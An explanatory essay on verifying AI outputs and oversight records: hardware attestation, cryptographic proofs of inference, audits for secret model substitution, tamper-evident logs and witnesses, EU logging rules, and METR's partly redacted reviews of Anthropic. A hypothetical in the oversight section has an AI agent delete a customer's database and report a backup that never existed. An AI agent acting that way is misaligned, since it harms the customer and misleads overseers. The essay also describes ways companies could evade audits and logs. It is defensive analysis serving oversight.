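The council now has to trust the chip manufacturer. Song says this means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through signs such as timing or power use. The method works only on certain graphics processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

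Attestation can work correctly and still give false assurance. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of services that offer attested AI, found in May 2026 that one of them ran its models on software that let the operator log in remotely. The start-up script that set up this access was part of the attested software, so the attestation was accurate, and no check by the customer could fix the problem. A matching hash is useful only if somebody trustworthy has read the software it identifies. Another service in the review got a better grade because it published every software version change, and the customer's program refused a new version until somebody had reviewed it.

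### Proofs that a particular model ran

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The company publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then send each answer with a proof that running the model with those weights on the request gives that answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights.

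Until recently, proving which model produced an answer was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs would reveal whether a routing service had secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had tampered with the answer. Two other systems appeared the same month, Song's FlashProve-Next and the one Solberg describes in *Sable* (2026).

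| System | Parameters of the tested model | Cost of proving | Size of a proof and time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are used for each token | About 72 times normal use per graphics processor, 94 times under the heaviest load | 18.8 MB; 17 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 times normal use, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB; 19 seconds |
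| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | 8 MB; about 0.01 seconds |

The figures for FlashProve come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and do not mean that every word of an answer has a proof. According to Solberg, who developed a rival system, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and an optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. If someone cuts an answer short, the shortened version still passes as a complete answer. Sable's proofs cover the whole answer, including where it stops, but they are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

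Both systems also require the company to run a slightly different model. AI services normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the last digits can vary from one run to the next. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model to whole numbers, which give the same result every time. In Solberg's test, the converted 32-billion-parameter model's most likely token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. The company would have to serve the converted model to its customers for the proofs to cover the outputs they receive.

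FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = ½ and k = 105, a cheating company's proof has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of passing. The company could keep making new proofs until one passed, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which brings the chance to 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in two trillion. But at this default σ, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering σ to 10% requires 691 checks of each kind instead of 105, which makes proving about 6.6 times as much work.

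Some methods need much less computation because they give weaker guarantees. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds less than 1% to the work of running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation that an older system took 388 seconds to prove, but the method replaces cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how easily different models can be told apart.

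People can also infer more from a proof than it establishes. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a company can declare a very large model but choose secret weights that make most of it do no useful work. The proofs remain valid because the company did commit to those weights, so customers who pay for size would be cheated without any flaw in the cryptography. The council would therefore need to know that the commitment belongs to an independently tested model. The software has a gap too, since according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, computer-checked protocol and running code all match.

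At these prices few companies will prove every answer, but proving a random sample may be enough. An auditor could choose the sample after the company had sent its answers, and demand proofs for those alone. If a proof costs 72 times as much as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 raises total costs by about 7%. A company that used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers would have a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about one in 38,000, of passing 100 such checks. Random checks seem the most practical use of the technology for now, if the company serves a model it can make proofs about.

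### Auditing a service from outside

Most AI services offer neither attestation nor proofs, so auditors have to check the answers for signs that the company substituted a different model. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a good audit should rarely flag an honest company, rarely miss a substitution, and still work when the company tries to evade it.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found 187 academic papers that used 17 of these services. They then tested 24 models sold by three of the services, using a program that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions,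 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers.

These results cast doubt on research that used the resellers, since the papers may describe a different model from the one they name. But Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution and does not prove substitution or intent. Lower scores alone could come from an unstable service. A reseller that passes a check can also change models the next day.

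Honest companies make audits harder by running the same model with different settings. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / typical spread

Unusual settings shift the scores of all answers together, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than legitimate settings would produce, it reports a substitution.

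For each of the 26 honest services, the method made a false accusation in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a cheaper model supplied 10% of 200 answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In the worst case, the substitute was a previous version of the same model. The method never detected it when it supplied 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

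An auditor needs the advertised model's weights to use this method, which rules it out for outside audits of closed models such as Claude or Gemini. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show their users. Customers of closed models still depend mostly on the company's own statements.

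### Code and the actions of agents

In an AI agent, the model proposes a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Evidence about the model covers only part of this process.

In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) extended proofs of inference to whole agent runs. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. Such a proof could show that a particular model, given a particular task and particular tool results, issued a command to delete a file. It could not show that the tool results were true, a limitation Song also lists for FlashProve-Next. If an agent relied on a false web page, the proof would show only that the page was part of its input.

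Version-control programs such as Git give code its own provenance system by letting people sign each change they submit. If a programmer submits code that an AI wrote, the signature identifies the programmer's key, and readers learn of the AI only if the programmer or the tool adds a note. Knowing who submitted the code is often more useful than knowing which AI wrote it, because the programmer is responsible for the change.

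### A signed report pasted into an email

Suppose the council receives its flood report as a PDF with a valid Content Credential from the AI company. An official pastes two paragraphs into an email to a councillor and changes the cost of the wall from €4 million to €3 million. The councillor has much less evidence than the official had:

| Claim | Evidence in the signed PDF | Evidence in the email |
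|---|---|---|
| The AI company sent it | The company's signature | None, or a watermark if the text is long enough |
| The named model wrote it | The company's statement, if the credential names the model | None |
| It answers the council's request | Only what the company added about the request | None |
| The wall will cost this much | None | None |

The council's mail server may sign the email, but the signature shows only which organisation sent it. Even if the AI company's detector found a watermark in the pasted text, it would not reveal the new figure, because nearly all the words around that figure are still the model's. The councillor could then reasonably conclude that AI wrote the passage and wrongly attribute the €3 million figure to the AI.

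The official could have prevented this by attaching the PDF. The councillor's software would validate the file, and comparing the two texts would reveal the changed figure. Nobody could then blame the AI for the €3 million, but the councillor would still have to ask an engineer whether €4 million was right.

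## Can provenance protect the records used to oversee AI?

The official who changed a figure in the flood report left no trace in the email. An AI company could do the same to a record that its regulator relies on. Regulators, outside evaluators and a company's own safety staff rarely observe a model directly. They read its logs, test results, incident reports and auditors' reports. The company under examination writes and stores most of these records.

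Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database at 2:14 one morning. The company files an incident report, and six months later a regulator asks for the report and the agent's log. The regulator needs these records to have four properties, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold:

| Property | How it could fail | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Somebody later deletes the command from the log | Hashes and signatures, with copies held outside the company |
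| Complete | The agent's software never logged the command | A database that refuses commands without proof of logging |
| Accurate when written | The log states that the agent made a backup first, because the agent reported one that did not exist | A separate check of the backup |
| Available to the overseer | The company withholds the log or has already erased it | A legal duty to keep records and hand them over |

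Cryptography deals well with the first failure. It can help with the second if engineers build the whole system around the log, but it does little about the other two.

### Hash chains

Signing each log entry separately would not protect the log, because the company holds the key. It could delete an entry, or write a different one and sign that. A hash chain makes each entry depend on everything before it. If eᵢ is entry number i and H the hash function, the software computes

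hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Deleting the 2:14 command changes every later hash. But the company can recompute the chain after the deletion, and the new chain will look valid. Giving the latest hash to an outsider, say every night, protects the log. The company then can't change anything logged before that night without producing a chain that no longer matches the outsider's copy. It can still change each day's entries until it hands over that night's hash.

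*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for AI agents, traces this idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Schneier and Kelsey later designed logs in which an intruder who takes over the machine can't change entries from before the break-in without being detected. That helps a company defend its log against hackers, but a regulator also has to consider that the company itself may want to change the log.

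Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor needs all the entries after it, half a million on average. Many of them may contain other customers' data.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A Merkle tree, the structure that C2PA uses to check video in blocks, avoids this problem. Take a log with eight entries. The software combines their hashes in pairs into four, then two, then a single root:

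R₈ = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

Here h₁₋₄ is the combined hash of the first four entries and h₅₋₈ is the combined hash of the last four. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, then publishes the signed summary. A transparency log is an append-only record that works this way.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and the hashes h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. The auditor hashes entry 3, then combines the result with h₄, then with h₁₋₂ and finally with h₅₋₈. If the final hash equals the signed root, the auditor knows the entry is in the log without having seen the other seven entries.

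Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. For a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Proofs in working systems can be somewhat larger. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needed 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

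A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor kept the root, h₁₋₄, from when the log had four entries. The operator now supplies h₅₋₈. If the old root combined with h₅₋₈ gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays about as short as a proof of inclusion.

A company can therefore publish its roots while keeping the log confidential. It should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry such as "no incidents today" and confirm the guess by hashing it.

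### Different logs for different people

The company could also keep two logs, one with the deletion for its own engineers and one without it for the regulator. Each log would have its own signed roots, and every proof in it would work. Neither reader could detect this alone, but if they compared roots for the same number of entries, they would find two different hashes signed by the company, which is strong evidence against the company.

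The engineers and the regulator may never talk to each other, so newer logs use witnesses. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it saw. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for proof that the log has only grown, and signs the root if the proof is correct. The witness sees only hashes, so the company doesn't have to show it any secret entries. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

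If there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, two conflicting logs can both pass only if at least

2k − n

witnesses sign both. With ten witnesses and seven required signatures, four would have to be dishonest or compromised. The log also keeps working if three of the ten are offline. These figures assume that the witnesses really are independent, and ten witnesses that the AI company pays and hosts would add little to its own signature.

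### Certificate Transparency

Every secure website already relies on such logs. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used them to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which authorities submit the certificates they issue. In 2015 the logs revealed that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. *Right to History* reports that the system now protects billions of certificates.

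Certificate Transparency gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates without signed promises from log operators to include them, so an authority that skips the logs sells its customer a certificate that Chrome will reject. AI companies usually have no comparable reason to log every command an agent runs, because an unlogged command works just as well.

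Certificate logs are also public, so a website's owner can look for certificates it didn't order. A log of an AI agent's work contains customers' data and trade secrets, so few outsiders will be able to look for mistakes in it. Customers could still check their own part of the log if each received a signed receipt for every request. A customer whose database had vanished could then show that the company's log was missing an entry.

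### SCITT

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, is trying to extend this approach beyond certificates. Its project is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An issuer signs a statement, such as "this program passed our security review", and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone who later receives the statement and receipt can check both without contacting the service.

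SCITT is designed mainly for software supply chains, but a statement can be about anything, including a model's test results. The policy may require the issuer to have a known identity or the statement to have a certain form, but a statement can meet these requirements and still be false.

For test results, the order of registration matters. Suppose a model is as likely to pass as to fail a noisy safety test. A company that runs the test five times and registers only the best result has a

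1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

chance of having a pass to register. The record of that run would be unaltered and accurate, yet badly misleading. If the company had to register each run before starting it, four of the five registrations would have no result attached, and an auditor could ask what had happened to them.

### Logs for AI agents

Several projects have applied tamper-evident logs to AI systems. *Atlas* (2025) combined secure hardware with transparency logs to record how developers built a model. Work in 2026 has turned to recording what agents do. *Right to History* describes PunkGo, which records an agent's actions in a Merkle-tree log at the operating-system level. *NovaFabric* seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature, an external timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log, so that an investigator can replay the session.

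*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the content of each event and lets the operator reveal some events without revealing the rest. It also places hashes on a blockchain, which gives outsiders a copy of them that the operator can't change. But its designers state that completeness is not one of their goals. The recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives every event.

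*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) addresses one way events go missing from records. Software often reports that it has recorded something while the record is still only in memory, so a crash at that moment loses it. The study's system makes explicit, for each request, whether the record of a decision must be safely stored before the software acknowledges it. The study describes the system as a local evidence mechanism, so it would still need an outside log or witnesses to guard against its own operator.

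The cryptography adds little overhead. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) measured a Merkle-tree system built for small devices such as sensors. It processed more than 130,000 entries a second and used less than 5 MB of memory for 100,000 records. *Right to History* cites an older system that built an append-only record into the trusted part of a computer and slowed the computer by about 4%. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims for less than a millisecond per event, which is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to answer. Storing the logs safely, retaining them and paying people to read them will probably cost more than computing the hashes.

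Such low overhead makes it practical to copy Chrome's rule. The customer's database could refuse any command from the agent without a receipt from the log. The 2:14 deletion could then not have happened without appearing in the log. The guarantee would cover only systems that enforce the rule, so an agent with a second, ordinary password to the database could still act without leaving an entry.

Auditors can also look for gaps by comparing records from different sources. If the company billed a customer for 1,000 model calls and the log contains 990, ten are missing from the log. Attestation can show which logging software was running, but not whether the agent's message about a backup was true.

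### The European logging duty

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and authorities can demand to see them.

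The duty was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

The Act's logging articles therefore cover completeness and access, the two properties that hashes can't supply. They don't require hash chains, signatures or witnesses, so a company could comply with an ordinary log that its staff can edit. Six months is also short, because a regulator who learns of the deleted database in the seventh month may find that the company has lawfully erased the log. A published root would still prove that the log had existed, but nobody could recover the entries from it.

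The duty covers high-risk systems, not the research inside an AI company. Much of the evidence about whether the most capable models are dangerous comes from that research, and outsiders see that evidence only if the company lets them.

### What METR saw and the public did not

In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published three reviews of Anthropic. They are a useful test because the disputes they raised were almost entirely about evidence readers could not see, and nobody suggested that anyone had forged or altered a record.

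*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report, dated August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did, even if the report had a perfect signature.

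The two reviews of 5 November were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much more access this time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, with about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

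According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This safeguard was valuable because readers at least knew roughly what was missing.

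Outsiders still couldn't check the conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that the main public measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave a speed-up of 1.9, but that other reasonable analyses of it gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public evidence is therefore compatible with a small change or a very large one, and METR's reasons for settling near two are partly in the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, but outsiders can't verify this.

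The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described the speed-up of Anthropic's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording may have been defensible. Anthropic could have signed and time-stamped both versions,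 and both would have passed every provenance check despite their difference in emphasis.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A transparency log of METR's findings would have had nothing to record. A registered plan would have shown everyone that the result was missing, though in this case METR disclosed that the check had been dropped.

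### Who should see the evidence?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company does not publish everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access and asks them to publish their evidence and conclusions. It also said that the details redacted from the November assessment could speed up other AI developers. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since a faster race would leave less time to deal with the risks.

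The UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade soon asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

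Byrne has the better argument on this point. Anthropic has already let METR's staff see the evidence, so it accepts that outsiders can keep the evidence secret. It could reasonably ask for strict conditions, such as a reading room where copying is banned, because a leak from a committee would be hard to undo. But it has so far given no reason why members of parliament could not read the report under such conditions. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, and suggests that the US Congress demand the full version.

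Until somebody else sees the evidence, the public has to trust METR, and there are reasons to do so. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. METR also disclosed that one team member had a conflict of interest, having declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and no signature can show whether this pressure influenced its report.

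In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in September that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She also doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks the greatest need is for more concrete evidence from both companies and outside investigators. This seems right, and it makes tamper-evident records a lower priority than producing the evidence itself, though they will become more useful as companies produce more records worth protecting.

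The result of a test can stay hidden from the public even when the test itself is strongly protected. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August trial in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini. Google could not see the questions, AVERI could not see the model's weights, and secure hardware helped enforce both rules. AVERI gave Google the results in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

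Provenance could still solve a small part of the METR dispute. METR could add a random number to each paragraph of its full report, hash each result, and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. The public version would show the open paragraphs, only the hashes of the redacted ones, and the tree's signed root. Readers could count the missing paragraphs. If Anthropic later gave the committee a full copy, its members could confirm that every paragraph matched what METR wrote in November. A court could run the same check in ten years if somebody had kept the text.
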